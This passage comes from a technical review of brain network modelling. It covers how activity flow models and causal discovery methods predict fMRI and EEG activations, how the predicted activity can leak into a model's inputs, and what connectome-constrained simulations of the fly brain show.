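| PC without directions | 0.91 | 0.45 | 5 | 0.87 |
| PC with directions | 0.91 | 0.45 | 3 | 0.72 |

The map based on correlation had the most false connections and gave the worst predictions, with an R² of about −165, so testing predictions can reveal a very bad map.

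Prediction accuracy is much less useful for choosing between the other methods. Regression and PC without directions predicted equally well, although 44% of the connections that regression found were false, compared with 9% for PC. CombinedFC predicted best, even though more than a third of its connections were false, but it also found many more of the real connections than PC did. A researcher who saw only the prediction scores could not tell which kind of error each map contained, false connections or missing ones.

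The model that came closest to a causal account, PC with directions, had the second-lowest score. The algorithm gave the correct direction to 83% of the real connections it found. Using only inferred causes as sources lowered r from 0.87 to 0.72 and R² from 0.74 to 0.52.

Sanchez-Romero and colleagues attribute this drop to the loss of information from the target's effects, as the chain example would suggest. That is probably not the whole reason, because the directed version also drops every connection that the algorithm could not orient, and some of those must have come from real causes. Nodes in the true networks typically had between six and seven direct causes, while the directed models used three sources. Part of the drop may therefore come from missing causes. Running the model with each node's true causes, which are known in a simulation, would separate the two explanations.

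The simulations also made the PC algorithm's task easier than real scans would. The researchers recorded every node, made every influence linear, and added no measurement noise. The algorithm's precision on real scans is probably lower than 0.91.

### The same comparison on brain scans

The team then applied the five methods to scans of 176 people from the Human Connectome Project, with the cortex divided into 360 regions and 24 task conditions. Nobody knows the true network here, so only the predictions have a score:

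| Method | r | R² |
|---|---|---|
| PC without directions | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| CombinedFC | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| PC with directions | 0.74 | 0.53 |
| Multiple regression | 0.60 | 0.33 |
| Correlation | 0.57 | −710 |

Ignoring direction again improved the predictions, but even the directed PC models did much better than regression, which had beaten them in the simulations. When people moved their left hand, the directed models correctly generated positive activations in the motor areas of the right hemisphere, which control that hand. The correlation models generated hugely inflated negative values across the entire cortex.

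The PC models may predict better because they have few sources, which makes them less sensitive to noise. To test this, the researchers kept only the strongest connections in the other networks, so that each had as many connections as the undirected PC network. The accuracy of predictions from correlation and regression fell to r = 0.48 and 0.53, while that of combinedFC stayed at 0.77. Accuracy therefore depends on which connections a method keeps, not only on how many.

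This does not fully rule out noise as the explanation. CombinedFC and PC select a few regions and then estimate their weights from scratch. Regression estimates 359 weights per region from about 1,200 time points, and selecting the strongest afterwards does not make them more accurate. Some of PC's advantage may therefore come from less noisy weights rather than a more accurate causal map.

Peterson and colleagues measured how serious the noise can be by estimating each person's connections twice, from separate resting sessions. The two sets of weights correlated at only 0.11 with partial correlation, compared with 0.64 with graphical lasso, which pushes uninformative weights to zero, and 0.80 with ordinary correlation. Ordinary correlation is therefore highly repeatable, but its false connections also recur across sessions.

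Yet when the researchers used the weights to generate activations in a task where people had to respond to some shapes but not others, the unstable partial correlations did better than the stable ordinary ones. The average r was 0.57 for partial correlation, 0.49 for ordinary correlation and 0.72 for graphical lasso. Peterson and colleagues suggest that some of the errors in noisy weights cancel out when the model adds up hundreds of flows. If so, an accurate total is only weak evidence that any particular flow is right.

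The study tested two other ways of reducing noise. Graphical ridge shrinks all the weights without pushing many to zero, and principal component regression first condenses the regions' signals into a smaller number of shared patterns. Both generated task activations about as well as graphical lasso, but they were much worse at recovering the connections of simulated networks. Their weights correlated with the true ones at 0.61 and 0.50, respectively, compared with 0.81 for graphical lasso. In the people whose activations they predicted, their weights also correlated less with the pathways reconstructed from diffusion imaging, at 0.22 for graphical ridge and 0.20 for principal component regression, compared with 0.32 for graphical lasso. Diffusion imaging has errors too, but both comparisons suggest that maps of different quality can predict activations about equally well.

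Another approach is to look for connections that persist whatever the brain is doing. In *Latent functional connectivity underlying multiple brain states*, McCormick, Arnemann and colleagues (2022) took correlations measured at rest and during several tasks, leaving out the task whose activations they wanted to predict, and used factor analysis to extract what those correlations had in common. The activity flow model reached r = 0.66 with these latent weights, compared with 0.56 with resting-state weights. The latent weights did significantly better in 68% of regions and worse in 1%.

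Latent connectivity is less likely than resting-state connectivity to reflect something peculiar to lying still in a scanner, but it is still based on correlations. If C drives both A and B at rest and during every task, the false connection between A and B will be among the most persistent in the data.

### A model of one prefrontal region

Sanchez-Romero and colleagues also used the directed PC weights to explain the activity of a single region, Area 8C in the right prefrontal cortex. This region is more active during a hard memory task, in which people judge whether each picture matches the one shown two pictures earlier, than during an easier version, in which they compare each picture with a fixed target. Neuroscientists have usually attributed prefrontal activity in such tasks to neurons within the region that keep one another active. The activity flow model can use only activity from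 other regions, so it tests whether their input could account for the effect.

On average, the region's measured activation was 8.3 higher in the hard version than in the easy one. The directed model generated a difference of about 5.5, two thirds of the measured difference, while the correlation model generated 52.2. The largest contribution in the directed model, 1.7, came from a region in the parietal cortex. Of the 18 strongest contributors, 15 belonged to the frontoparietal network, which is active in many demanding tasks, and three to the default mode network.

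The model also explained 47% of the variance between people in the size of the effect. Sanchez-Romero and colleagues treat this figure as an estimate of how much of the effect comes from input from other regions rather than activity within Area 8C. But the figure measures how well the model predicts who has a larger or smaller effect. People who try harder might show larger effects in many regions, and activity in one region would then predict activity in another even if neither drove it. A region that sustained its own activity and sent it to others could produce the same pattern if the PC algorithm got some of the directions wrong.

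Unlike a correlation map, the model still provides specific claims to test. If the parietal region drives Area 8C, suppressing the parietal region during the hard version should reduce activation in Area 8C. The researchers say an ideal study would use stimulation and lesions to verify such influences.

### Whether a causal model is worth a lower score

Sanchez-Romero and colleagues anticipated that a causal method might predict less well, but they argue that it would still be worth using as long as it predicted better than chance. They want models that could guide treatment. A doctor who stimulates one region to change another needs the connection between them to be real and needs to know which way it runs. The researchers therefore put avoiding false connections ahead of finding all the real ones. They acknowledge that missing real connections is also a problem, because a treatment could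 then have side effects that the model did not predict.

This is a reasonable choice for that purpose, but if a less causal model can score higher on the held-out test, the score cannot be the main reason for believing the more causal one. The case for the directed PC model depends on how well the algorithm recovered known networks and on whether its assumptions hold in the brain. One assumption is that no common cause is missing. The study covered the whole cortex but nothing beneath it, and its simulations did not include hidden nodes. Other algorithms allow for unrecorded causes, but the researchers say it is not yet clear how to build activity flow models from the output of those algorithms.

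Some philosophers doubt that functional connectivity can explain anything. Carl Craver objects that in such networks "the nodes aren't working parts, and the edges are only correlations". Kostić and Khalifa, in *Does Functional Connectivity Explain?*, call this the "Wrong Stuff Objection" and argue against it. They accept, for the sake of argument, that correlations between arbitrarily chosen patches of brain do not explain anything by themselves. But they reply that researchers usually explain by combining a property of the whole network with an account of what that property does. A wiring diagram also needs such an account. For example, the wiring of the worm *C. elegans* explains how efficiently its nervous system passes on information only once someone points out that most neurons are a few steps apart, so signals spread quickly.

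Kostić and Khalifa's main causal example is a study of epilepsy by Helling, Petkov and Kalitzin. The researchers measured how synchronized the signals were between different points on the scalp, and averaged this over all pairs. In patients starting or reducing medication, the average fell in those who responded well and rose in those who responded badly. Kostić and Khalifa conclude that too much synchrony across the brain causes seizures, and that the drugs act as interventions on it.

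However, the drugs may not count as interventions on synchrony, because a drug that calms individual neurons could reduce both seizures and synchrony without one causing the other. Woodward makes a related objection, that functional connectivity is an effect of the brain's wiring and activity and so cannot explain that activity. Kostić and Khalifa answer that it could still explain something else, the seizures. They also cite computer simulations in which the link between synchrony and seizures held whether the researchers changed the strength of the wiring or a property of the local tissue.

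Even if the argument about epilepsy succeeds, it does not justify reading an activity flow model causally. The argument concerns an average over the whole brain, for which the position of each electrode does not matter. An activity flow model depends on the weight of each individual connection, which it treats as a route along which one region affects another. Kostić and Khalifa do not defend that use, and they say that functional connectivity models typically cannot show that two regions influence each other and that their own account does not require it.

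## Keeping the answer out of the inputs

An activity flow model can pass its test because of leakage, even if every connection in it is real. The researcher leaves the target's measured activation out of the sum, but traces of it may remain in the sources' recordings or in the weights, in which case the model partly predicts the target from itself. Cole's definition of held-out activity excludes leakage by requiring that activity to be independent of the data used to build the model. Brain recordings violate this requirement in several ways, and each needs its own remedy.

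### Blur between neighbouring regions

In fMRI, a region's recording contains some of its neighbours' signal. Suppose region S is silent, but its recording picks up a fifth of the signal from the neighbouring target region, T. At rest, S's recording always equals 0.2 × T, so regression gives the connection from S to T a weight of 5. When a task raises T to 3, S's recording rises to 0.6, and the model predicts 0.6 × 5 = 3 for T. The prediction is perfect, although no activity flows between the two regions. Taking the weights from a separate resting scan does not help, because S's recording picks up T's signal in both scans.

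The usual remedy is to exclude data from around the target. Cocuzza, Sanchez-Romero and colleagues (2024), in *Distributed network flows generate localized category selectivity in human visual cortex*, removed every point on the cortical surface within 10 mm of the target, then averaged the remaining points into source regions. A neighbouring region can still contribute, but only through points more than 10 mm from the target.

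The gap also removes real information, since neighbouring regions often exchange activity. When a gap lowers the score, as it did in the study of convergent eye movements, the drop does not show how much of the original score came from blur and how much from real connections.

### Signals that reach every electrode at once

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures voltages on the scalp, often a thousand times a second. The electric field from one patch of brain reaches electrodes all over the head almost instantly. Researchers use a model of the head to estimate how much each brain location contributed, but the estimate for one location still contains some activity from others.

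Mill, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *Network modeling of dynamic brain interactions predicts emergence of neural information*, dealt with this by using only past activity to predict future activity. Their model computes a target's activity at time t from the ten preceding time points, which are 5 ms apart:

aⱼ(t) = Σ aᵢ(t − k) × wᵢⱼ(k) + Σ aⱼ(t − k) × cⱼ(k), for k from 1 to 10

The first sum covers every source i, and wᵢⱼ(k) is the weight of source i's activity on target j after k steps. The second sum adds the target's own earlier activity, weighted by cⱼ(k).

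Ordinary noise filters would undermine this design. They usually process a recording forwards and then backwards, so each filtered value depends partly on later ones, and the target's present activity affects the past values used as inputs. Mill and colleagues used filters that only run forwards, which delay the signal but don't let later values affect earlier ones.

A less obvious leak comes from the previous time step. Brain activity changes little in 5 ms, so if some of the target's signal spread into a source one step ago, that copy still helps predict the target now. The researchers used regression to remove the target's signal from every source at each moment before they ran the model. This also removes any real activity that the source and target share at the same instant, but the predictions became slightly more accurate.

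### Weights estimated during the task

Most activity flow models take their weights from a resting scan, but connections may change when a person performs a task. Weights estimated from the task scan could capture those changes, but they could also contain the task activity the model is supposed to predict, because a stimulus drives many regions at once.

Suppose every picture raises activity in region A by 2 and in region B by 1, but the regions aren't connected. During the scan, B's response is always half of A's, so regression gives a weight of 0.5. The model then generates 2 × 0.5 = 1 for B, which is correct only because the weight is the ratio of the two activations the model is supposed to explain.

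The remedy is to estimate each region's average response to the stimuli, subtract it from the recording, and compute the weights from what is left, mainly variation from one trial to the next. In this example nothing is left, so the false connection disappears. In a real scan, people pay more attention to some pictures than to others, and both regions may respond more strongly to those. Subtracting an average does not remove that shared variation.

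*The Functional Relevance of Task-State Functional Connectivity* (2021) compared weights from task scans with weights from resting scans. The weights changed little between rest and task, but the task weights predicted activations substantially better, and the paper concludes that the changes are probably important for how the brain performs tasks. The better predictions support that conclusion only if the weights don't include the stimuli's average effect, because leakage of that effect would also improve the predictions.

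McCormick and colleagues avoided the most direct form of this leak by estimating the weights without data from the task they wanted to predict. Their latent weights still predicted better than resting ones, so some improvement is possible without that task's data. But people also look at pictures in other tasks, and this may drive many of the same regions together.

### Feedback from the target

An fMRI activation combines activity over many seconds, which is long enough for a target region to influence the source regions used to predict it. For example, the fusiform face area responds more strongly to faces than to other pictures. If it produced this preference by itself and sent the result to other regions, their activations would also reflect the preference. A model whose weights have no direction could then predict the preference from those activations and appear to explain how it arises.

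Cocuzza and colleagues first tried to limit this by excluding other regions known to respond to faces, including the occipital face area and parts of the frontal lobe. Without those sources, the model still tended to generate strong face selectivity for the same people. However, people's ranking could stay the same even if everyone's score fell, and feedback could leave a weak preference for faces in regions not classified as face-responsive.

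A stronger design uses only sources that lack the property the researcher wants to explain. The model then cannot copy the property from one region to another, so the connections have to create it.

### Face selectivity from the primary visual cortex

In the main test of this kind, Cocuzza and colleagues used only V1, the primary visual cortex, as the source. V1 responds to simple features, such as edges, at particular places in a person's view. The targets were four groups of regions that respond most to bodies, faces, places and tools, respectively. The scans came from 352 people in the Human Connectome Project, who had seen pictures from all four categories during a memory task. The researchers split the people into halves and analysed each half separately.

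They measured selectivity as a region's response to its preferred category divided by its average response to the other three, so a score of 1 means no preference. A weighted sum can create selectivity that its sources lack. Suppose one point in V1 responds to faces with 2 and to places with 1, while another responds to faces with 1 and to places with 3. On average, V1 responds less to faces (1.5) than to places (2). With weights of 0.8 from the first point and 0.1 from the second, the target's responses are:

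faces: (2 × 0.8) + (1 × 0.1) = 1.7

places: (1 × 0.8) + (3 × 0.1) = 1.1

The target now responds about 1.5 times as strongly to faces as to places. The information that distinguishes the two was already in V1's pattern of activity, and the weights turned that difference in pattern into a difference in overall response.

The table gives average scores for the right hemisphere in the first half of the sample. The "From V1, then whole cortex" scores come from a two-step model, which sends the activity generated from V1 over the connections of the whole cortex. The "From measured whole cortex" scores come from the ordinary model, which uses measured activations and is more open to feedback.

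| Category | V1 itself | Generated from V1 | From V1, then whole cortex | From measured whole cortex | Measured in target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies | 0.63 | 1.12 | 1.41 | 1.35 | 1.67 |
| Faces | 0.87 | 1.14 | 1.26 | 1.33 | 1.37 |
| Places | 0.64 | 1.13 | 1.94 | 1.80 | 2.59 |
| Tools | 0.66 | 1.07 | 1.09 | 1.12 | 1.15 |

Flows from V1 alone generated a statistically significant preference in all four targets. The paper calls these flows sufficient for category selectivity, but they produced less than half of the measured preference. The measured preference for faces was 0.37 above the no-preference value of 1, and the V1 model produced 0.14 of that, or 38%. For places it produced only 8%. These shares are approximate because the researchers rescaled each person's activations before dividing them, and the resulting ratios depend on where zero falls on the new scale.

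The two-step model came much closer, and for bodies and places it generated more selectivity than the ordinary model did. Scores this high therefore don't require feedback in the measured activations.

The scores for V1 itself are all below 1, which is puzzling because if they simply compared V1's responses to the four kinds of picture, the category with the strongest response would score above 1. To guard against feedback, the researchers subtracted V1's average response to the category in question from every point in V1, which may explain the scores. The subtraction would remove a general rise in V1's activity, but not a change that feedback had caused in the pattern of activity.

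The team tested whether the specific pattern of connections mattered by shuffling the connections 100 times while preserving their strengths and the number at each point. The real connections generated more selectivity than the shuffled ones for bodies, faces and places, but not for tools. The score of 1.07 for tools is therefore not evidence that the tool regions' specific connections with V1 produce their preference for tools.

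The researchers ran a stricter check on the ordinary model by giving each target the connections of one of the other three. These regions all process pictures, so their connections should be more alike than random ones. Selectivity still fell in all 12 swaps, though only narrowly when the tool regions received the place regions' connections (p = 0.04).

The team also sent the activity generated from V1 through the visual system alone, repeating the calculation until the values settled. The match to the targets' activations across 24 task conditions generally improved with each step, but face selectivity fell from 1.14 to 1.03 and then to 0.90, so the model lost its preference for faces. Researchers who want to explain a particular function therefore need to test for that function directly.

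### Finger movements from rules and stimuli

In *Constructing neural network models from brain data reveals representational transformations*, Ito, Yang and colleagues (2022) applied this design to a whole task, from reading instructions to pressing a button. In the scanner, 96 people read three rules and then applied them to two successive stimuli, each a coloured bar with a tone. For example, they might have to judge whether both bars were red. They answered with the index or middle finger of one hand. Each set of rules combined one of four logical rules, one of four sensory rules and one of four movement rules, giving 64 possible sets.

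The model has three layers, and its weights come from a 14-minute resting scan:

motor activity = f(rule activity × W₁ + stimulus activity × W₂) × W₃

The inputs are the activations measured while people read the rules and those measured for the stimuli. W₁ and W₂ carry this activity to ten "conjunction hubs", regions that may combine rules with stimuli. The function f sets negative totals to zero, and W₃ carries the result to the part of the motor cortex that controls the fingers. Unlike in the standard method, the model computes the hubs' activity itself, so errors there can spread to the output.

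Ito and colleagues found the hubs using an artificial neural network trained on the same task. They compared the activity patterns that different rules and stimuli produced in the network's hidden layer, the units between its inputs and outputs. They then chose the ten brain regions where the relationships among activity patterns for the same rules and stimuli best matched those in the hidden layer. They did not adjust the brain model's weights to improve its performance.

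The researchers balanced the simulated trials so that the inputs contain no usable information about the correct finger. Each rule and stimulus appears as often in trials that call for the index finger as in trials that call for the middle finger. The average input is therefore the same for both fingers, and a model that only adds and multiplies by fixed weights must produce the same average output for both.

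A smaller example shows how f gets around this. Let the rule r and the stimulus s each be +1 or −1, and let the index finger be correct when they match and the middle finger when they differ. Both r and s average 0 for each finger. Without f, a hub that adds them gives 2 and −2 on the index-finger trials and 0 on both middle-finger trials, so its average is also 0 for each finger. With f, the −2 becomes 0, which raises the index-finger average to 1 and leaves the middle-finger average at 0, so the hub's activity distinguishes the two fingers.

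The team simulated 960 trials per person and averaged the output into four patterns, one per finger. They trained a classifier on the simulated patterns of 72 people and used it to identify fingers from the measured patterns of the other 24. It chose the correct finger 62.65% of the time for the right hand and 77.58% for the left (chance was 50%). When they removed f, accuracy fell to 50.72% and 45.73%, as expected from the balanced design.

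This is good evidence that the model created the distinction between the fingers and did not copy it from the inputs. But the researchers did part of the task for the model by picking out the relevant feature, which a person has to do without help. If a rule concerned colour, for example, they supplied the activations for colour and set those for the bar's orientation and the tone to zero.

The result also depends on choices that the theory does not fix. Accuracy hardly changed with 20 hubs instead of 10, but with 30 it fell to 43.54% for the left hand, and with 40 it was not above chance for either hand. The network estimated from the brain did better than 97.0% of shuffled versions for the left hand but only 86.4% for the right.

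### Motor activity from the preceding 50 milliseconds

Mill and colleagues used their time-lagged model to predict activity in each of 35 motor regions, using only regions outside that group as inputs. They recorded EEG from 32 people who judged whether lines were horizontal or vertical, or whether tones were high or low, and answered with the left or right index finger. They estimated the model's weights from a ten-minute resting recording made before the task.

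At each moment, a classifier used activity in the motor regions to predict which hand the person was using. Its accuracy peaked at 82.3% on the generated activity and 79.8% on the measured activity. The researchers caution against reading much into this small advantage, which they think may come from fitting noise. The two accuracy curves matched closely over time, with a correlation of 0.97 for the group average and 0.78 for individuals.

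As in the fMRI studies, the model reproduced the pattern of activity much better than the amount. In individuals, the generated and measured differences between the two sides of the motor network had similar shapes over time (r = 0.82), but R² was only 0.25.

These scores come from the full model, which includes the target's own activity over the previous 50 ms. Since brain activity changes gradually, that alone could account for much of the accuracy. The connections do contribute something, because shuffling them while keeping the target's past intact made the predictions significantly worse. Mill and colleagues also built ten models that each used a single brain network as the source, without the target's past. The classifier could identify the hand from the activity generated by each of the ten, so other regions' past activity was enough to distinguish the hands.

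However, the distinction was already present in the sources. The classifier could identify the hand from measured activity in every major brain network, and earliest in the motor network. The model may therefore be passing on information that already exists elsewhere, which is a weaker result than creating it. Mill and colleagues acknowledge that future versions will need to separate the emergence of new information from its spread, probably with a nonlinear function like the one Ito and colleagues used.

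Predicting future activity does not fully exclude feedback either. If the motor regions send their activity to a source, and that activity lasts, the source's recording will predict what the motor regions do next. The method reduces this problem by including the motor regions' own past activity when it estimates the weights, so a source that only repeats that activity should receive a weight near zero. If the recordings are noisy, though, the source may still add information about the motor regions' past activity that their own recordings missed.

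### A possible route and the actual one

Cole says that generating held-out activity tests "causal sufficiency", meaning whether the measured activity and connections are enough to produce the function. The studies of V1 and finger movements provide evidence of sufficiency for functions that were not already present in the same form in the inputs. This evidence counts against the idea that such functions can arise only from processing inside the target region. But a network that can produce a function may not be the one that produces it in the brain.

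In the example with r and s, one hub might compute f(r + s) and excite the index-finger area, while another might compute f(r − s) and inhibit it. With the first hub, the area's average activity is 1 when the index finger is correct and 0 when the middle finger is. With the second, the averages are 0 and −1. Both hubs produce a difference of 1 between the fingers, so a classifier that uses this difference to distinguish the fingers would do equally well with either.

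The first hub is active only when r and s are both +1, and the second only when r is +1 and s is −1. Recording the hub on individual trials would distinguish the two, and so would silencing it and seeing which trials' outputs changed.

Ito and colleagues examined the activity that their model generated in the hubs. The relationships between the activity patterns resembled those in the trained artificial network more closely with f (a similarity of 0.60) than without it (0.44). This suggests that the hubs combine rules and stimuli in a way that helps with the task. The comparison does not test whether the real hubs do the same on each trial, and the researchers had already chosen these regions because they resembled the artificial network. They also say that many other models could perform as well or better, and that the brain probably uses a longer series of steps than their single layer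 of hubs.

The weights raise a similar doubt because Cocuzza and colleagues estimated them with combinedFC, which does not show direction. A connection from V1 to the face area may therefore reflect influence running the other way. Excluding measured face-area activity from the sources does not correct that error. Ito and colleagues and Mill and colleagues used forms of principal component regression, which, in the study by Peterson and colleagues, predicted well but recovered known connections poorly.

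## Simulations over mapped wiring in the fly and the worm

In fruit flies and the worm *C. elegans*, researchers can trace the connections between neurons with an electron microscope and count the synapses, the contacts where one neuron signals to another. The resulting map, called a connectome, shows the direction of each connection. Researchers build it without using recordings of activity, so the target's activity cannot leak into it.

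A connectome leaves out the strengths of the connections and how much input a neuron needs before it responds. Researchers usually have to infer whether a connection is excitatory or inhibitory from the neurotransmitter, the chemical that a neuron releases at its synapses. A connectome-constrained model takes its wiring from the map and these other values from elsewhere, such as earlier experiments or training on a task.

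### A fly visual system trained to detect motion

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, simulated 45,669 neurons of 64 types, joined by about 1.5 million connections. The wiring came from detailed maps of small patches of the visual system, which the researchers combined and repeated across the visual field like a tile. Each connection has the weight

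weight = sign × number of synapses × strength per synapse

The map supplied the number of synapses, and data on neurotransmitters and their receptors supplied the sign. The strength per synapse was unknown, but the researchers assumed it was the same for every connection between the same two types of neuron. This left 734 free parameters. 604 were strengths, and the rest set each neuron type's resting voltage and how quickly it responds.

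To find these values, the team trained the model to estimate the speed and direction of movement at each point in video clips. A separate decoder produced each estimate using only the simulated neurons' activity at that moment, so the neurons themselves had to compare past and present. The team trained 50 models with the same wiring and compared the ten best with recordings from 26 published studies, none of which they had used in training.

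Experiments had established whether neurons of 32 cell types respond more to brightening or to darkening. The typical prediction of the ten models was correct for all 32 types, and the best model was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that T4 neurons detect the motion of bright edges, that T5 neurons detect the motion of dark edges, and that the neurons feeding them have no direction preference.

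Versions of the model with random values for the free parameters also accurately predicted the preference for brightening or darkening, so that result depends mainly on the wiring and the signs of the connections. These versions predicted direction preferences poorly, as did trained versions that specified only which cell types connect and not which individual neurons do, so predicting how the fly detects motion required both the detailed map and the training.

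Good performance on the training task would be much weaker evidence, because a network with a fly's wiring can learn tasks that no fly performs. The network in *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) keeps the wiring of a whole fly brain fixed, but the strength of every connection can be adjusted. It learned to add numbers such as 38 and 45.

### Fifty models with the same wiring

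Real T4c neurons, one of four subtypes of T4, respond to upward motion. Among Lappalainen and colleagues' 50 models, T4c neurons responded to upward motion in one group, responded to downward motion in a second, and had no preferred direction in a third. These groups' average errors on the training task were 5.297, 5.316 and 5.357, respectively. Liu (2026) calculates in *When Does the Real Wiring Win?* that a network reporting no motion at all would have an error of 5.77. Models whose T4c neurons preferred the wrong direction therefore did almost as well on the task as models that matched the real neurons.

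The difference came from Mi4 and Mi9, two types of neuron that inhibit T4c. In flies, Mi4 responds to brightening and Mi9 to darkening. The models whose T4c neurons preferred upward motion reproduced this, while those whose T4c neurons preferred downward motion had the two reversed. A researcher who recorded only T4c could therefore discard the wrong models and correctly predict how Mi4 and Mi9 respond.

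Later tests showed more variation. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) measured the preferred direction of all eight T4 and T5 subtypes in all 50 models. Of the 400 results, 190 were within 45 degrees of the direction found in flies, compared with 100 expected by chance. Lappalainen and colleagues had found that models with lower task error had more realistic direction selectivity, which is a reason to focus on the ten best models. But when Dhawan repeated the test with moving edges, only 51 of 80 directions were correct even in those ten.

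Dhawan also silenced the output of T4 and T5 and counted how many of eight motion clips each model still handled as it had before. In 40 models the number fell to two or fewer, but two models still handled six. The silencing removed eight of the 34 cell types that the decoder reads, so part of the drop may have come from the decoder losing input and not from damage to the circuit. Even so, two researchers who each had only one of these models could reach different conclusions about how much motion detection depends on T4 and T5.

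Nearly all the models made the same error on a new kind of stimulus. Flies respond to a certain stationary pattern of light and dark gradients by turning as if it were moving, and this illusion depends on T4 and T5. Dhawan predicted that at least 35 of the 50 models would reproduce it. Only three did so for one version of the pattern, and three others for a second version.

### Unknown gains and thresholds

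Neurons with the same connections can behave differently because they respond differently to the same input. A simple model of a neuron has a threshold, which is the input it needs before it becomes active, and a gain, which sets how steeply its activity rises after that:

activity = gain × (input − threshold), or 0 if the input is below the threshold

Suppose that neuron S excites A and B with weights of 1, A excites T with a weight of 1, and B inhibits T with a weight of −1. All thresholds are 0, T's gain is 1, and S has an activity of 2. If A has a gain of 2 and B a gain of 1, then A's activity is 4, B's is 2, and T's is 4 − 2 = 2. Swapping the two gains leaves the connectome unchanged, but A's activity is now 2 and B's is 4, so T's input is −2 and T stays silent.

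Recordings narrow the possible gains. If a researcher finds that T's activity is 2, the gains of A and B could be 2 and 1, 3 and 2, or any other pair that differs by 1. If the researcher also records A and finds an activity of 4, A's gain must be 2. B must then be reducing T's input by 2, so B's activity is 2 and its gain is 1, although nobody recorded it. If the thresholds were also unknown, the researcher would need recordings with S at more than one level.

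The last step depends on knowing the weight from B to T. Without the connectome, B's activity could be 2 with a weight of −1, or 1 with a weight of −2.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025) developed a general theory of this problem in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*. They used one simulated network, the teacher, to represent a brain, and trained a second, the student, to imitate it. The student had the teacher's connectome but not its gains and thresholds, and it learned from the activity of only some of the teacher's neurons. With a small number of recorded neurons, the student predicted the activity of the others well above chance. A student without the connectome could not do this. Two of the teachers used real fly wiring, one from the movement circuits of a larva and the other from the adult system that tracks which way the fly is facing.

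The number of recordings needed depended on how many independent patterns the network's activity contained, not on the network's size. For example, if the activity of a thousand neurons is always a mixture of three patterns, recording a few well-chosen neurons can be enough to determine how strong each pattern is at any moment. The theory also estimates which neurons would be most useful to record. Its main limitation is that the student obeys the same equations as the teacher and has a perfect wiring map, whereas a model of a real brain is always a simplification.

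Knowing a network's task can also narrow the options, especially if its connections are sparse. Lappalainen and colleagues tested this on artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits. They copied each network's wiring into a new network, trained the new network on the same task, and compared the activity of matching neurons. The median correlation was 0.85 with 10% of the possible connections present, but only 0.38 with 80%. When the new networks were also given a rough estimate of each connection's strength, the median correlation was above 0.9 however dense the wiring was.

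A correct wiring diagram therefore does not determine the activity. A model with an incorrect diagram can also match the activity. If B has a threshold of 3 and S never rises above 2, B stays silent. The model could then give the connection from B to T any weight, or leave it out, and still match every recording. Only a stronger input, or direct stimulation of B, would reveal the error.

Transformers have no unknown gains or thresholds. But a circuit diagram that shows only which heads feed into which omits most of what the parameters specify, so it does not determine what the heads do on a particular sentence. Even with full access to the parameters, if a head contributes nothing on any of the test sentences, those sentences cannot confirm its outgoing connections.

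### A whole fly brain with one free parameter

In *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024) simulated 127,400 neurons without training the model. They gave every neuron the same properties, which they took from earlier studies. Each neuron adds up its inputs, fires when its voltage reaches a threshold, and then resets. A connection's weight is its number of synapses times a constant, and its sign depends on the sending neuron's predicted neurotransmitter.

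The constant, the effect of a single synapse on voltage, was the only free parameter. The researchers chose 0.275 millivolts because, at that value, stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons 100 times a second made a motor neuron called MN9 fire at about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 helps extend the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube.

Most of the team's tests were interventions. Flies can carry genes that make chosen neurons fire or fall silent under light, so the researchers could manipulate the same neurons in the simulation and in the animal. In the largest test, they activated 106 cell types one at a time. The model predicted that 11 would make MN9 fire, and 10 of those made flies extend the proboscis. Four of the other 95 also caused extension, which the model had not predicted.

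The model's predictions were correct for 95% of the types, although always predicting "no effect" would have been correct for 87%, because only 14 types had an effect. More impressively, the model found 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm. Across all 164 predictions that the team could check, 91% were correct, or 84% excluding this experiment.

Some correct predictions were not obvious from the wiring. Two groups of touch-sensitive neurons in the antennae connect directly to aBN1, a neuron that triggers grooming. The first group connects through 103 synapses and the second through 78. In the simulation, only the first group strongly activated aBN1, and recordings in flies confirmed this. The second group also excited three neurons that inhibit aBN1, and when those three were silenced in the simulation, the second group could activate aBN1. The researchers had not yet tested this explanation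 in flies.

In one case, the model included the right wiring but simulated the wrong activity. Activating a neuron type called Phantom makes flies extend the proboscis, but it had no such effect in the model. Phantom inhibits a second type, which inhibits a third that drives MN9, so Shiu and colleagues suspect that Phantom works by releasing the third from inhibition. The model could not reproduce this because its neurons are silent unless something excites them, and inhibiting a silent neuron does nothing.

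The model's predictions also depend on which connections are assumed to excite and which to inhibit. The researchers assumed that the neurotransmitter glutamate inhibits, although in flies it can also excite. When they made it excitatory instead, the model no longer predicted that bitter tastes suppress feeding. Changing the constant by 30% in either direction had less effect, with 85% to 88% of predictions still correct.

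### When shuffled wiring is an unfair comparison

As a null model, Shiu and colleagues shuffled the connection weights across the brain. With the real weights, stimulating the sugar neurons activated MN9 in every simulation, but only one of 100 shuffled versions activated it. But they had chosen the model's constant so that the real wiring would pass nearly the same test, so the comparison doesn't show how the shuffled versions would perform with a constant chosen for them.

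Liu uses Lappalainen and colleagues' models to show how misleading such comparisons can be. Liu rotated every connection by 180 degrees, so that a neuron that had received input from its left now received it from its right. If the decoder is adjusted to match, the rotated network can do the task almost as well as the original, with an error of 5.36 compared with 5.25. But with the original parameters and decoder, its error was 7.01, worse than the 5.74 of a network whose connections Liu had scrambled in space. A poor score for altered wiring may therefore mean only that the other parameters no longer fit it.

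Tuning each version separately is fairer, but it may produce parameter values that no real fly has. Liu compared tuning methods in a model of the mushroom body, the part of the fly's brain that learns which odours predict reward or punishment. Odours activate Kenyon cells, which come in several subtypes, and Liu asked whether it matters which Kenyon cell has which outputs. With parameters tuned to the real wiring, the model scored 0.09 higher on odour memory than a version with shuffled outputs, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The advantage was the same when Liu tuned each version separately. But when Liu allowed only parameters consistent with evidence about which cells are the most excitable, the shuffled version scored 0.09 higher.

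The result depended on one unmeasured quantity, the share of active Kenyon cells that belong to the α′β′ subtype. Imaging of real flies suggests it is about 44%. At shares close to that, the model with real wiring learned adequately with only 1 of 120 parameter sets (under 1%), while the shuffled version did so with 34% of them. Since flies do learn odours, Liu attributes the poor result to something missing from the model rather than to the fly's wiring.

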